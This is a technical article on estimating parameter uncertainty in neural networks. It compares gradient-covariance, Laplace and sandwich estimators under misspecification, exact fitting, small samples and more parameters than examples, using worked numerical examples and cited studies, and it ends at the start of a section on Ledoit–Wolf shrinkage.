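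The gradient covariance and the curvature matrix had nearly the same eigenvectors. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the average correlation between different directions was 0.066, against about 0.2 for a randomly rotated matrix. Their eigenvalues differed, however, with gradient variance proportional to curvature raised to an exponent γ. For squared error, which Zhang and colleagues applied to the classifier's output probabilities, γ was between 0.96 and 1.12. For cross-entropy, it was between 1.08 and 1.51, depending on the dataset and architecture.

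An exponent γ above 1 distorts the relative sizes of the error bars, so no single correction factor can fix them. If one direction has 100 times less curvature than another, its Laplace variance is 100 times larger. Its gradient-covariance variance is about 145 times larger if γ = 1.08 and about 1,000 times larger if γ = 1.51.

Zhang and colleagues explain the exponent through the curvature of individual examples. H is the average of the per-example Hessians, while the gradient covariance behaves like the average of their squares, so it gives more weight to directions in which some examples have very strong curvature. They also argue that the identity cannot hold for a classifier with finite weights, since every training label is fixed and a correct model would have to give it probability 1. This argument applies to a network that can tell all its training examples apart, but it does not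 hold in general. In the coin example, G equals H at a finite fit because the same input occurs with both labels.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, found an even closer match in the steepest directions. For ten-class problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the top nine eigenvectors of H and of the gradient covariance spanned almost the same subspace. These directions come from the differences between each class's average gradient and the overall average. The ten differences span at most nine dimensions because they sum to zero when weighted by class size. This agreement is weak support for the error bars, because most of the parameter uncertainty lies in flat directions, which these comparisons leave out.

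The size of the dataset also matters. On a task of classifying emotions from brain recordings, *Affect and Effect* (2026) found that it took about 500 examples for G to approximate F, and that F could still be a poor substitute for the Hessian when the model was misspecified. The Gauss–Newton matrix seems to be a better substitute. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared curvature matrices for influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a network, and found that the exact Hessian performed about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or slightly better.

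Li and colleagues note that people still use G to rank parameters by importance despite the criticism. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that the most common method in continual learning, where a network learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, relies on even cruder approximations than G.

### Networks that fit their training data exactly

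Many networks have enough parameters to fit every training label. In regression, as such a network fits the labels, the residuals go to zero, and so do the per-example gradients and their covariance G. The Gauss–Newton matrix does not shrink with the residuals, and the Hessian approaches it.

The gradient-covariance estimate makes a network appear less certain the better it fits its training data. If the residual variance in the 100-example regression falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the gradient-covariance variance rises from 0.04 to 1. At a residual variance of 0.0001 it is 100, and it grows without bound as the residual variance approaches zero. The Laplace variance stays at 0.01 throughout.

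A prior masks this failure but does not fix it. As G vanishes, the estimate tends to I/δ, the covariance of the prior, as if the network had learned nothing from the data.

Re-estimating the noise variance from the training residuals makes the problem worse. If that variance is s², then H = 1/s² and G = s²/s⁴ = 1/s², so the two estimates agree again. But both give a variance of s²/N, which goes to zero, so the error bars become infinitely narrow instead of infinitely wide. The noise variance must therefore be estimated from examples that the network did not train on.

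In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the curvature and G both approach zero as the predicted probabilities of the observed labels approach 1, but G shrinks faster. If a yes/no classifier gives every observed label a probability of 0.99, each example has weight 0.01² = 0.0001 in G and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in the Gauss–Newton matrix. Without a prior, the variance estimated from G is therefore 99 times the variance estimated from the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the standard deviation is about ten times as large. At a probability of 0.999, the variance ratio is 999.

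### Sampled labels, held-out gradients and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to compute F instead of G. For each training input, we draw a label at random from the network's predicted distribution and compute the gradient of the loss for that label. The average outer product of these gradients is an unbiased estimate of F. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this estimate takes the same amount of computation as G, and they suggest that people avoid it mainly because deep learning libraries lack convenient implementations. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) also recommends F over G for Laplace approximations.

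In the regression example, the drawn labels have residuals with variance 1, as the model assumes, so the expected result is the correct curvature of 1. If every input is +1 or −1, using 100 drawn labels adds an error of about 14%. Drawing many labels per input repeats the lengthy computation of φ each time, so it is better to compute φ once and use the exact Gauss–Newton formula. Using the most likely label instead of a random one would be a mistake, because in regression that label is the prediction itself, which makes every gradient zero.

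Sampling labels from the model gives the gradient covariance the correct scale only under that model's assumptions. If the assumed noise variance is wrong, the estimated posterior spread is wrong. The estimate is also noisy for confident classifiers. If the top class has a predicted probability of 0.99, only about one sampled label in 100 produces a large gradient, and that label contributes almost all of the estimate.

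We can also compute G on held-out examples, whose residuals do not vanish when the network fits its training set. We still divide by the number of training examples, because those examples determined the parameters. The held-out gradients generally don't average to zero, so we should subtract their mean.

Held-out gradients contain information that the curvature lacks. Thomas and colleagues computed H and G on test images and used them to predict the gap between training and test loss, with a formula proportional to the trace of H⁻¹G. The formula predicted the gap very well across their networks, much better than the trace of H alone. But an overconfident classifier causes the reverse of the earlier problem. If it gives the correct label of a held-out example a probability of 0.001, that example has weight 0.998 in G and only 0.001 in the Gauss–Newton matrix. A few such mistakes make G far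 too large and the error bars far too narrow.

Early stopping ends training before the residuals collapse, but it leaves the parameters away from a minimum, and the derivations of both estimates assume a minimum. If the inputs in the regression example are Gaussian and training stops with θ still 0.5 away from its best value, G rises from 0.25 to 1.0, or to 0.75 with the mean gradient subtracted. The uncentred value equals H only by coincidence. Kunstner and colleagues show that the distortion can be severe far from a minimum. When they used F and G to rescale gradient steps in a linear regression on Boston house prices, the two steps could point in almost opposite directions.

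### Adding noise to the targets

Jamshidi, Haitsiukevich and Puolamäki (2026), in *Information Hidden in Gradients of Regression with Target Noise*, start from a setting where only the average gradient of each batch is available, as when several parties train a model together without sharing data. They consider linear regression with the loss ½(y − f)², whose Hessian is the covariance matrix S of the inputs. If the targets have noise variance σ² and the batches contain n examples, the covariance of the batch gradients is

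(σ²/n)·S + error/n,

where the error is at most a constant times the squared distance between the current and the true parameters. When σ² = n, the first term is exactly S, and the error term shrinks as the batches grow. The recipe is therefore to add Gaussian noise to the targets until their total noise variance equals the batch size, compute the batch gradients, and take their covariance.

This resembles drawing labels from the model, but it adds the noise to the observed label, so the original residual remains. The noise has to be large enough to make that residual negligible.

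The main theorem requires centred inputs without heavy tails. For d inputs and a permitted error of ε, the number of batches must grow like d/ε² and the batch size like d³/ε². The estimate is then accurate with high probability everywhere within a distance of order √d from the true parameters. Taken literally, this requires enormous batches, but Jamshidi and colleagues conjecture that much smaller ones suffice, and batches of more than 64 examples worked well in their experiments. They also prove that, for any fixed noise variance and batch size, there are parameter values at which the gradient covariance differs from S by at least 99% of the size of S.

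The tests used four public datasets, with linear models and small networks of 64 hidden units. The table gives the error of each Hessian estimate, calculated as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the estimate and the Hessian, divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the clean-target column, the batch covariance is multiplied by n to make it comparable to G.

| Dataset | Inputs | Linear model, clean targets | Linear model, noisy targets | Small network, noisy targets |
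|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy | 48 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bike sharing | 50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| California housing | 8 | 2.05 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The wave-energy data are a real example of an exact fit. The linear model's mean squared error on test data was about 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradients from the clean targets vanished and the estimate missed the entire Hessian. Using noisy targets reduced the estimate's error to 2%. Noisy targets also improved the estimate for the small networks, but Jamshidi and colleagues have no theory for that case yet.

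The method has two limitations for computing error bars. First, it recovers the Hessian of the unscaled squared loss, so we must still multiply the inverse by a noise variance estimated from held-out data. If the original noise level is unknown and we add noise of variance n anyway, the recovered matrix can be up to twice the correct size, which makes the standard deviations too small by a factor of up to √2. Second, the error is measured relative to the largest eigenvalue. An error of 0.2 can exceed the curvature itself in directions with less than a fifth of the maximum curvature, and those directions dominate the inverse. The results therefore support using the method to speed up training, which Jamshidi and colleagues demonstrate, more than using it to estimate parameter variances.

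## What does the sandwich estimate measure, and is it a posterior?

The gradient covariance G is an unreliable substitute for the Hessian H, but unlike H, it measures how much the slope of the training loss varies from one set of examples to another. The sandwich estimate, H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N, uses both matrices to estimate how far the minimum of the loss would move if someone collected a new dataset of the same size. It is called a sandwich because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

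### Deriving the sandwich

Let θ* be the parameter value that minimises the expected loss over the data distribution, rather than the average loss L over N examples. If the model is correct, θ* is the true parameter. Otherwise, it is the pseudo-true value, whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted value θ̂. Expanding it around θ* gives

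0 = ∇L(θ̂) ≈ ∇L(θ*) + H·(θ̂ − θ*),

and therefore

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(θ*).

The vector ∇L(θ*) is an average of N per-example gradients. Their expected value is zero, because θ* minimises the expected loss, and their covariance is G, so the average has covariance G/N. Multiplying a random vector by a fixed matrix A changes its covariance from S to ASAᵀ, and H is symmetric, so

Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹(G/N)H⁻¹ = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N.

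Since θ* is unknown, we compute G and H at θ̂.

Stefanski and Boos (2001) credit Peter Huber with introducing M-estimators in papers of 1964 and 1967. An M-estimator solves an equation of the form Σᵢ ψ(yᵢ, θ) = 0, and here ψ is the per-example gradient. Halbert White discussed the sandwich for misspecified likelihoods in 1982, and according to *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) it is now widely used with maximum-likelihood estimation.

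The derivation doesn't assume that the loss is a log-likelihood, so rescaling the loss doesn't change the sandwich estimate. When we dropped the factor 1/8 from the loss in the measurement example, H rose to 2 and G to 16, and both the Laplace and the gradient-covariance estimates became far too small. The sandwich estimate of the variance is still correct at 16/(2² × 100) = 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2.

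The derivation does need other assumptions, most of which the statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out in a notebook page, *Propagation of Error to the Rescue?* (2023):

- Training reaches an exact minimum of the average loss, away from any boundary of the parameter space.
- As N grows, the average loss and its first two derivatives approach the expected loss and its derivatives.
- The expected loss has a single minimum θ*, and θ̂ approaches it.
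- The Hessian at that minimum is positive definite. Shalizi added in February 2026 that the symmetries of neural networks conflict with this.
- The per-example gradients have finite variance.
- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.

None of these requires the model to be correct. The variance formula doesn't require θ̂ to be Gaussian either, although the usual intervals do. If the examples come in groups, such as ten scans from each patient, we can drop the assumption of independence within a group by summing each group's gradients before taking outer products. The number of independent units is then the number of patients.

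The formula uses the curvature of the expected loss, which second derivatives on the training examples may miss when the loss isn't smooth. Suppose we summarise the 100 measurements by their median, which minimises the average of |xᵢ − θ|/2. Each term's second derivative is zero except at its kink, so H computed from the examples is zero. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (Nava and Sigrist, 2026) shows that the relevant curvature under misspecification is that of the expected loss, which for a quantile equals the probability density of the data at that quantile. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, the density at the median is 0.199. Every squared gradient is 1/4, so the sandwich variance is 0.25/(0.199² × 100) = 0.063. The median therefore has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the mean.

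With weight decay, the curvature becomes H + (δ/N)I and the centred matrix C replaces G, as Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026) derive in *Ribbon*. The sandwich estimate then measures the scatter of θ̂ around the minimum of the penalised expected loss, but not the bias from the penalty. In a direction that no example constrains, weight decay shrinks the parameter to zero on every dataset, so the sandwich variance is zero while the posterior variance is the prior's, 1/δ.

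### Errors in opposite directions

The table below uses the same 100-example regression, with an assumed noise variance of 1, and adds two residual variances to the earlier value of 0.25. Each cell gives the estimated variance of θ and, in brackets, how often a 95% interval built from that variance would contain θ* over repeated datasets.

| Residual variance | Gradient-covariance estimate | Laplace estimate | Sandwich estimate |
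|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 (100%) | 0.01 (99.99%) | 0.0025 (95%) |
| 1 | 0.01 (95%) | 0.01 (95%) | 0.01 (95%) |
| 4 | 0.0025 (38%) | 0.01 (67%) | 0.04 (95%) |

Noisier labels enlarge the per-example gradients, which narrows the gradient-covariance error bars because that estimate inverts G. Larger gradients also mean that the minimum would move further between datasets, and the sandwich variance rises accordingly because it uses G without inverting it. The two estimates agree only when G = H. For a single parameter, the product of the two variances always equals the square of the Laplace variance, as in 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.01².

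The sandwich estimate also fails when a network fits its training data almost exactly, but it becomes far too small instead of far too large. At a residual variance of 0.0001, the estimate is 0.000001. In this case, the training residuals no longer resemble the network's errors on new data.

When the misfit varies with the input, no single noise variance can correct the Laplace estimate. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x + x²/2 + noise with 1,000 points, the slope's entry in H was 1 and its entry in G was 3.5. The sandwich standard deviation is √(3.5/1000) = 0.059, which matches the scatter of the slope over repeated datasets, whereas the Laplace estimate was 0.032. Most of the difference comes from redrawing the inputs, since the slope would scatter by only 0.032 if we kept the same inputs and redrew only the labels. The sandwich estimate therefore measures how much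 the slope would vary if we drew an entirely new dataset, including new inputs.

### The posterior under misspecification

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a Gaussian in total variation distance when no parameter value gives the true distribution. This Gaussian is centred on the maximum-likelihood fit, and its covariance is the inverse Hessian of the expected loss, divided by N. The sandwich is instead the covariance of the fit over repeated datasets.

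Both results come from the expansion behind the ordinary theorem, hᵀΔ − ½hᵀHh, with the expected Hessian in place of the Fisher information. The quadratic term sets the posterior covariance, H⁻¹, and the linear term sets the posterior centre, H⁻¹Δ. Δ is fixed for any one dataset but varies across repeated datasets with covariance G, so the centre varies with covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹. The posterior covariance does not involve G, because Bayes' rule uses the assumed likelihood as if it were correct.

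The conditions are close to those of the ordinary theorem, with the pseudo-true value in place of the true parameters. The posterior must shrink towards that value at a rate of 1/√N. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that this rate follows from the existence of certain statistical tests, and that these tests exist when the parameter space is compact and the model is suitably continuous. The correct formula comes after the paper's Lemma 2.2, and the one in the introduction is the inverse of the sandwich.

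Their example is a Gaussian with an assumed variance of 1 and a different true variance, as in the table. The Bayesian intervals are centred correctly but have the wrong width, so their coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends this conclusion to models with several levels of parameters, whose posterior variances can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sandwich variances. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, shows that when the true model is unknown, the sandwich is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator of θ*, so repeated sampling cannot justify a posterior narrower than the sandwich.

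Schmitt and colleagues present the sandwich as the covariance of the posterior in a misspecified model, but Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem does not support this. The Laplace estimate, with the prior precision added, is the right choice for the posterior of the network as specified. The sandwich gives the sampling spread, which may be what the user needs, but calling it a posterior misleads readers about what the error bar means.

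A user who dislikes the width of the posterior can also improve the likelihood, such as by correcting the assumed noise variance in the regression example. This gives an ordinary posterior that agrees with the sandwich estimate.

### The right error bar for the wrong parameter

The best-known objection to the sandwich estimate is David Freedman's, in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006). He argued that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may give the right variance, but the parameter being estimated may be of no interest.

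In the example of the straight line fitted to a curve, the best line predicts 3.5 at x = 3, and the sandwich standard deviation of that prediction is 0.18. The true mean there is 7.5, 22 standard deviations away. The interval is correct for the best line's prediction but useless for predicting y.

King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that if the sandwich and ordinary standard errors differ greatly, the researcher should treat the gap as a sign that the model is wrong and look for a better one. This is sound advice for a fully specified likelihood, but it goes too far for least squares. A gap can arise just because the noise is larger at some inputs than at others, and the fitted line still estimates the mean correctly. Andrew Gelman goes further in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017) and says he would model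 unequal variances and clustering directly.

Müller (2013) defends the sandwich from within Bayesian statistics in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*. He considers someone who makes decisions about the pseudo-true value and incurs a loss for errors. In large samples, their average loss over repeated datasets is generally lower if they replace the posterior with an artificial one, a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood fit with the sandwich as its covariance. *A Bayesian ‘sandwich’ for variance estimation* (2022) describes a related construction by Kim (2002), which builds a likelihood from the estimating equations alone and leads to the same variance in large samples.

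*Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) tested a sandwich posterior in a small simulated regression with unequal noise. Adding accurate prior information made the confidence intervals more accurate and better calibrated. A bare sandwich estimate has no prior, so it cannot use such information.

Müller's result doesn't answer Freedman's objection, because it assumes that the user cares about the pseudo-true value θ*. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* notes Müller's warning that θ* must remain the object of interest, and White had written that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". So the disagreement is about how close θ* is to the quantity the user wants.

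Whether the sandwich is useful for a neural network depends on what is misspecified. If the network is flexible enough to represent the true conditional mean, that mean minimizes the expected squared error whatever the distribution of the noise. The sandwich therefore suits a flexible regression network with the wrong noise model, but not a network too small for its task. Huch and Keane (2026) describe an unusually favourable case in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*. They trained a network to approximate the choice probabilities in an economic model, then used it to fit the model's parameters. If the network's average error in the log-likelihood shrinks faster than 1/N, the ordinary standard errors are valid. Otherwise, they use the sandwich for a pseudo-true value, which a more accurate network would bring closer to the true one.

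Some statisticians adjust the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power, which multiplies H by a constant. A power of 4 would give the right posterior width in the regression with residual variance 0.25. In the line-and-curve example, however, the intercept's entry in G is 1.5 and the slope's is 3.5, so the intercept needs a power of 1/1.5 and the slope a power of 1/3.5. No single power gives both the right width.

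### The jackknife and the bootstrap

We can also derive the sandwich by changing the weights of the training examples. Suppose we minimise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ(θ), with every weight wᵢ equal to 1 in the original fit. Differentiating the condition for the minimum with respect to wᵢ shows that increasing one weight slightly moves the fit at a rate of

∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ/N.

Removing example i, which changes its weight from 1 to 0, therefore moves the fit by about H⁻¹gᵢ/N. The jackknife is a method that refits the model N times, leaving out one example each time, and adds up the squared movements. The infinitesimal jackknife replaces the refits with the derivative above:

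Σᵢ (H⁻¹gᵢ/N)(H⁻¹gᵢ/N)ᵀ = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N.

This equals the sandwich estimate exactly, for any N. Some versions divide by N − 1 in place of one factor of N, which changes the result by 1% with 100 examples.

The bootstrap repeatedly draws N examples from the dataset with replacement and refits the model. Each example's weight wᵢ is the number of times it is drawn. To first order, the fitted parameters move by −H⁻¹Σᵢ(wᵢ − 1)gᵢ/N. The weights have mean 1, variance 1 − 1/N and a slight negative correlation. Since the gradients sum to zero at the minimum, the covariance of this movement is again H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N.

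A true bootstrap also includes effects beyond first order. Gibson and colleagues prove that a full refit moves the parameters by order 1/√N and differs from its linear approximation by order 1/N. The approximation therefore improves as the dataset grows, provided the refitted network stays near the original minimum. A network retrained from a new random start usually ends up elsewhere, so a bootstrap of networks trained from scratch also includes the training variability that the sandwich leaves out.

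Donald Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap (1981) draws the weights on the data points from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive random fractions that add up to 1. The covariance of the linearised fit is then H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(N + 1), so in one sense the sandwich does describe a posterior. The Bayesian bootstrap treats the whole distribution of the data as unknown, without assuming that it has the network's form, and each set of weights is one plausible version of that distribution. The spread of the best-fitting θ across these versions is a posterior spread for θ*. This posterior comes from a different model than the one whose likelihood was used to train the network, and it does not use the network's prior.

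### Coverage in recent experiments

Gibson and colleagues adapted the Bayesian bootstrap to neural networks in a method called Ribbon. After one training run, Ribbon repeatedly draws Dirichlet weights for the training examples. For each draw, it computes a linear approximation of how the parameters would move and the resulting change in the predictions. A concentration parameter α sets how uneven the weights are, and the parameter covariance is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(Nα + 1). Setting α = 1 gives the Bayesian bootstrap, but in practice Ribbon tunes α on validation data, so the tuning sets the overall scale of the error bars and the sandwich determines only their relative sizes.

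The first test was a regression on y = sin(x) with noise whose standard deviation grew from 0.05 at x = 0 to about 0.19 at the edges of the training range, −π to π. The networks had one hidden layer of ten units and assumed a constant noise variance, so they were deliberately misspecified. Gibson and colleagues built 90% intervals for the noise-free function and counted how often they contained sin(x) across ten datasets. They also tested inputs between 4 and 6, outside the training range.

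| Method | Coverage inside the training range | Coverage outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% |
| Laplace estimate | 75% | 75% |
| Bootstrap with retraining | 74% | 61% |
| MCMC | 82% | 96% |
| Dropout at test time | 88% | 0% |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | 18% | 37% |

Ribbon's ranges came closest to 90% coverage and took 0.03 seconds to compute after training, compared with 19 seconds for MCMC. However, Ribbon approximates a bootstrap, and the actual bootstrap covered only 74%. Ribbon's better coverage probably comes more from tuning α than from the sandwich. A fairer test of the sandwich would tune the scale of the Laplace estimate in the same way.

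For a 641-parameter network predicting California house prices, Ribbon's 90% prediction intervals covered 91.4% of the test districts, and the Laplace estimate's covered 95.8%. These intervals also include the noise in the prices, which makes them less sensitive to the parameter covariance. On handwritten digit classification, Ribbon and the Laplace estimate gave nearly the same results. Both had a calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, of about 0.08. An ensemble had the best accuracy.

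Ribbon users should also check which curvature matrix the software computes. Gibson and colleagues list G itself as one option for approximating H. With that choice, H⁻¹GH⁻¹ reduces to G⁻¹, so the method returns the gradient-covariance estimate with all of its faults.

Luo and Ji studied a Bayesian version in which the estimator is the posterior mean, computed by MCMC. Giordano and Broderick had shown in 2023 that the influence of example i on a posterior mean is N times the posterior covariance between that example's log-likelihood and the quantity of interest. The MCMC draws provide this covariance, so the method needs neither a Hessian nor refitting. For a Gaussian posterior, the influence is the same −H⁻¹gᵢ as above.

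Their first study estimated the indirect effect of X on Y through M as the product of two regression slopes. When the Gaussian model was correct, 95% intervals from the posterior standard deviation, the infinitesimal jackknife and the bootstrap all had coverage between 93% and 97%. The table shows the results when the errors had heavy tails and a spread that depended on the predictors. Each row summarises 400 simulated datasets, and each cell gives the average standard error, with the coverage in brackets.

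| N | Actual standard error | Posterior standard deviation | Infinitesimal jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.191 | 0.073 (71%) | 0.130 (93%) | 0.133 (94%) |
| 500 | 0.179 | 0.047 (59%) | 0.106 (92%) | 0.105 (92%) |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | 0.034 (58%) | 0.098 (94%) | 0.097 (93%) |

The jackknife agreed closely with the bootstrap and took about a tenth of the time or less at N = 500 and above (0.3 seconds against 3 seconds at N = 1,000). Both estimated the standard error much better than the posterior standard deviation did, but they were still only half the actual standard error at N = 1,000, and the gap widened as N grew.

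The gap arises because the design breaks one of the sandwich's assumptions, which is a more basic cause than the occasional extreme observations that Luo and Ji cite. The noise in Y grows exponentially with M, while the tails of M fall off only exponentially, so for about 6% of the values of X the noise in Y has infinite variance. As a result, the actual standard error did not shrink between N = 200 and N = 1,000, whereas it would have shrunk in any problem the sandwich was designed for.

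Luo and Ji calculated coverage by checking whether each interval contained the average of the estimates over all 400 datasets, rather than a true value. Their figures therefore show whether the intervals have the right width, but not whether the estimator is biased, which was Freedman's concern.

Their second study estimated the share of variance explained by membership in five groups, using 200 to 600 observations. The posterior standard deviation was 21% to 33% too small, and intervals based on it had coverage of 83% to 85%, compared with 89% to 92% for the jackknife and 92% to 93% for the bootstrap.

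### Small samples

The sandwich estimate is usually too small in small samples because it uses residuals in place of the true errors. Fitting pulls the model towards each example, which shrinks that example's residual. In linear regression with equal noise variance σ², the residual of example i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), where the leverage hᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the example's label affects its own prediction. The leverages add up to P, so the average squared residual has expected value σ²(1 − P/N) rather than σ².

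The standard corrections undo this shrinkage. The simplest multiplies the whole estimate by N/(N − P). Another divides each squared residual by 1 − hᵢ, which removes the bias if the noise variance is the same for every example. A third divides by (1 − hᵢ)², which is equivalent to replacing each residual with the one from a fit that leaves out that example, and it usually overcorrects slightly. For a network, using held-out gradients serves the same purpose and doesn't require computing leverages.

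Even when N is large, the sample may be too small for some parameters. Suppose a parameter is the average outcome of a group with only three examples. Each example has a leverage of 1/3, so the sandwich variance is on average a third too small, however many other examples the dataset contains. The variance estimate is also very noisy because it uses only three residuals. If the noise is Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval has 75% coverage. Correcting the bias raises this to 81%. The remaining shortfall comes from using the Gaussian multiplier of 1.96 instead of the correct 4.30, which comes from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

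Imbens and Kolesár, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, recommend that researchers routinely use a method by Bell and McCaffrey that handles both problems. It combines a bias correction with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the inputs. A low number of degrees of freedom is also a useful warning that few examples determine the parameter.

These corrections work only while P is well below N. With 50 parameters and 100 examples of equal leverage, the uncorrected sandwich variance is half what it should be, and a 95% interval has coverage of about 83%. Multiplying the variance by N/(N − P) = 2 corrects this. When P reaches N, a linear model fits every label exactly, so the residuals are zero and the sandwich estimate stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

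## What has to be added when there are fewer examples than parameters?

When a network has more parameters than training examples, the gradient covariance matrix G has no inverse, so we can't compute the uncertainty estimate from it directly. We have to add a term to G before inverting it, and in some directions in parameter space that term alone determines the error bar.

### Directions that no gradient reaches

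Suppose a network has three parameters, and training with weight decay on two examples ends with the per-example gradients g₁ = (1, 2, 0) and g₂ = (2, 0, 1). The vector v = (2, −1, −4) is perpendicular to both, so

Gv = ½·(g₁(g₁ᵀv) + g₂(g₂ᵀv)) = 0.

An invertible matrix never sends a non-zero vector to zero, so G has no inverse. To first order, moving the parameters along v does not change the loss on either example.

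The same argument works at any size. A vector perpendicular to all N gradients must satisfy N linear equations in P unknowns, so when P exceeds N there are at least P − N independent solutions. The rank of G, the number of independent directions it covers, is therefore at most N. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, give this proof for the covariance of any set of measurements, and show that estimating the mean from the same data lowers the maximum rank to N − 1. The rank of G is also at most N − 1 at a minimum without weight decay, because the gradients there sum to zero.

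Large networks have far fewer training examples than parameters. *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses an image classifier with 11 million parameters trained on 50,000 images, so G can cover less than 0.5% of the directions in parameter space. The Gauss–Newton matrix can cover more, because each image can contribute a direction for each of the 100 outputs, but that gives at most five million directions, less than half of the total.

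Some empty directions would stay empty in any sample, such as the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every image. Others are empty only because the sample is small, and a new dataset of the same size would fill some of them and empty some that are now filled.

### Zero variance or a chosen variance

In the example, N·G has eigenvalues 7, 3 and 0. The pseudoinverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero alone, which gives variances of 1/7, 1/3 and 0. A variance of 0 along v would mean that the position in that direction is known exactly, but the data contain no information about it. Adding δI before inverting gives variances of 1/(7 + δ), 1/(3 + δ) and 1/δ instead. The variance along v is then large if δ is small, and it depends only on the δ we choose.

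The table shows the resulting variances of the three parameters, and of a prediction whose gradient φ equals g₁.

| Method | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 0.147 | 0.263 | 0.066 | 1.00 |
| δ = 0.01 | 19.2 | 5.02 | 76.3 | 0.998 |
| δ = 1 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| δ = 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0096 | 0.0099 | 0.047 |

The pseudoinverse makes θ₃ look like the best-determined parameter, whereas with δ = 1 it is the worst determined. This is because most of θ₃ lies along v, and the pseudoinverse assigns zero variance in that direction. Hartlap and colleagues "strongly discourage" using the pseudoinverse when P is above N − 1, because the bias of the result depends on the true covariance and no simple factor corrects it.

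Raising δ from 0.01 to 1 cuts the variance of θ₃ by a factor of 94 but cuts the variance of the prediction by less than a fifth. The prediction depends only on directions that the gradients cover, so the data determine its variance as long as δ is small compared with 3 and 7. At δ = 100, the added term outweighs the data in every direction. An input unlike the training examples is more likely to have a φ with a large component along v, in which case δ mainly determines the error bar.

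### Trouble before N falls to P

G is invertible when there are more examples than parameters, but its inverse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true gradient covariance is the identity, so every direction has variance 1. The eigenvectors of G point where these particular gradients happened to vary most or least, so its largest eigenvalues are too big and its smallest are too small. For large matrices, the eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², where c = P/N (the Marchenko–Pastur law).

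The table uses N = 1,000. Its last column is the average factor by which the inverse of G exceeds the true inverse. For Gaussian gradients with a known mean, this factor is N/(N − P − 1).

| P | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Inverse too large by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 2.00 |
| 900 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 10.1 |

With twice as many examples as parameters, the variances are on average about twice their correct values, and the standard deviations are about 40% too large. In the flattest direction of G, the variance is nearly 12 times its correct value.

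Hartlap and colleagues warn about the opposite error, confidence regions that are too small. In the astronomical analyses they had in mind, the inverse covariance of the measurements sets how much weight the data get, so overestimating the inverse gives the data too much weight. Here the inverse is itself the parameter covariance, so overestimating it widens the error bars.

Multiplying the inverse by (N − P − 1)/N removes the average bias under the same assumptions, but not the random error, which we can calculate exactly for Gaussian gradients. The estimated variance of a single parameter scatters by about 6% around its average when P = 500, and by 53% when P = 990. *Parameter inference with estimated covariance matrices* (2015) shows that neglecting such scatter in the measurement setting makes posteriors on average too broad in the centre and too narrow in the tails. Averaging over the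 possible true covariances replaces the Gaussian likelihood with a modified t-distribution.

*Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya, 2013) derives nearly the same factor, 1/(1 − P/N), without assuming a Gaussian. It does assume that each sample's entries are fixed linear combinations of independent variables, which is not true of per-example gradients. In regression, for example, one random residual scales every entry of a gradient.

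When P exceeds N, the largest eigenvalues of the sample covariance are too large. In *Covadapt*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan, a developer considers 200 samples in 10,000 dimensions with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The 200 non-zero eigenvalues must add up to about 10,000, the total variance, so they average about 50. The largest was about 60, and the correction described next reduced it to about 1.6.

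### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

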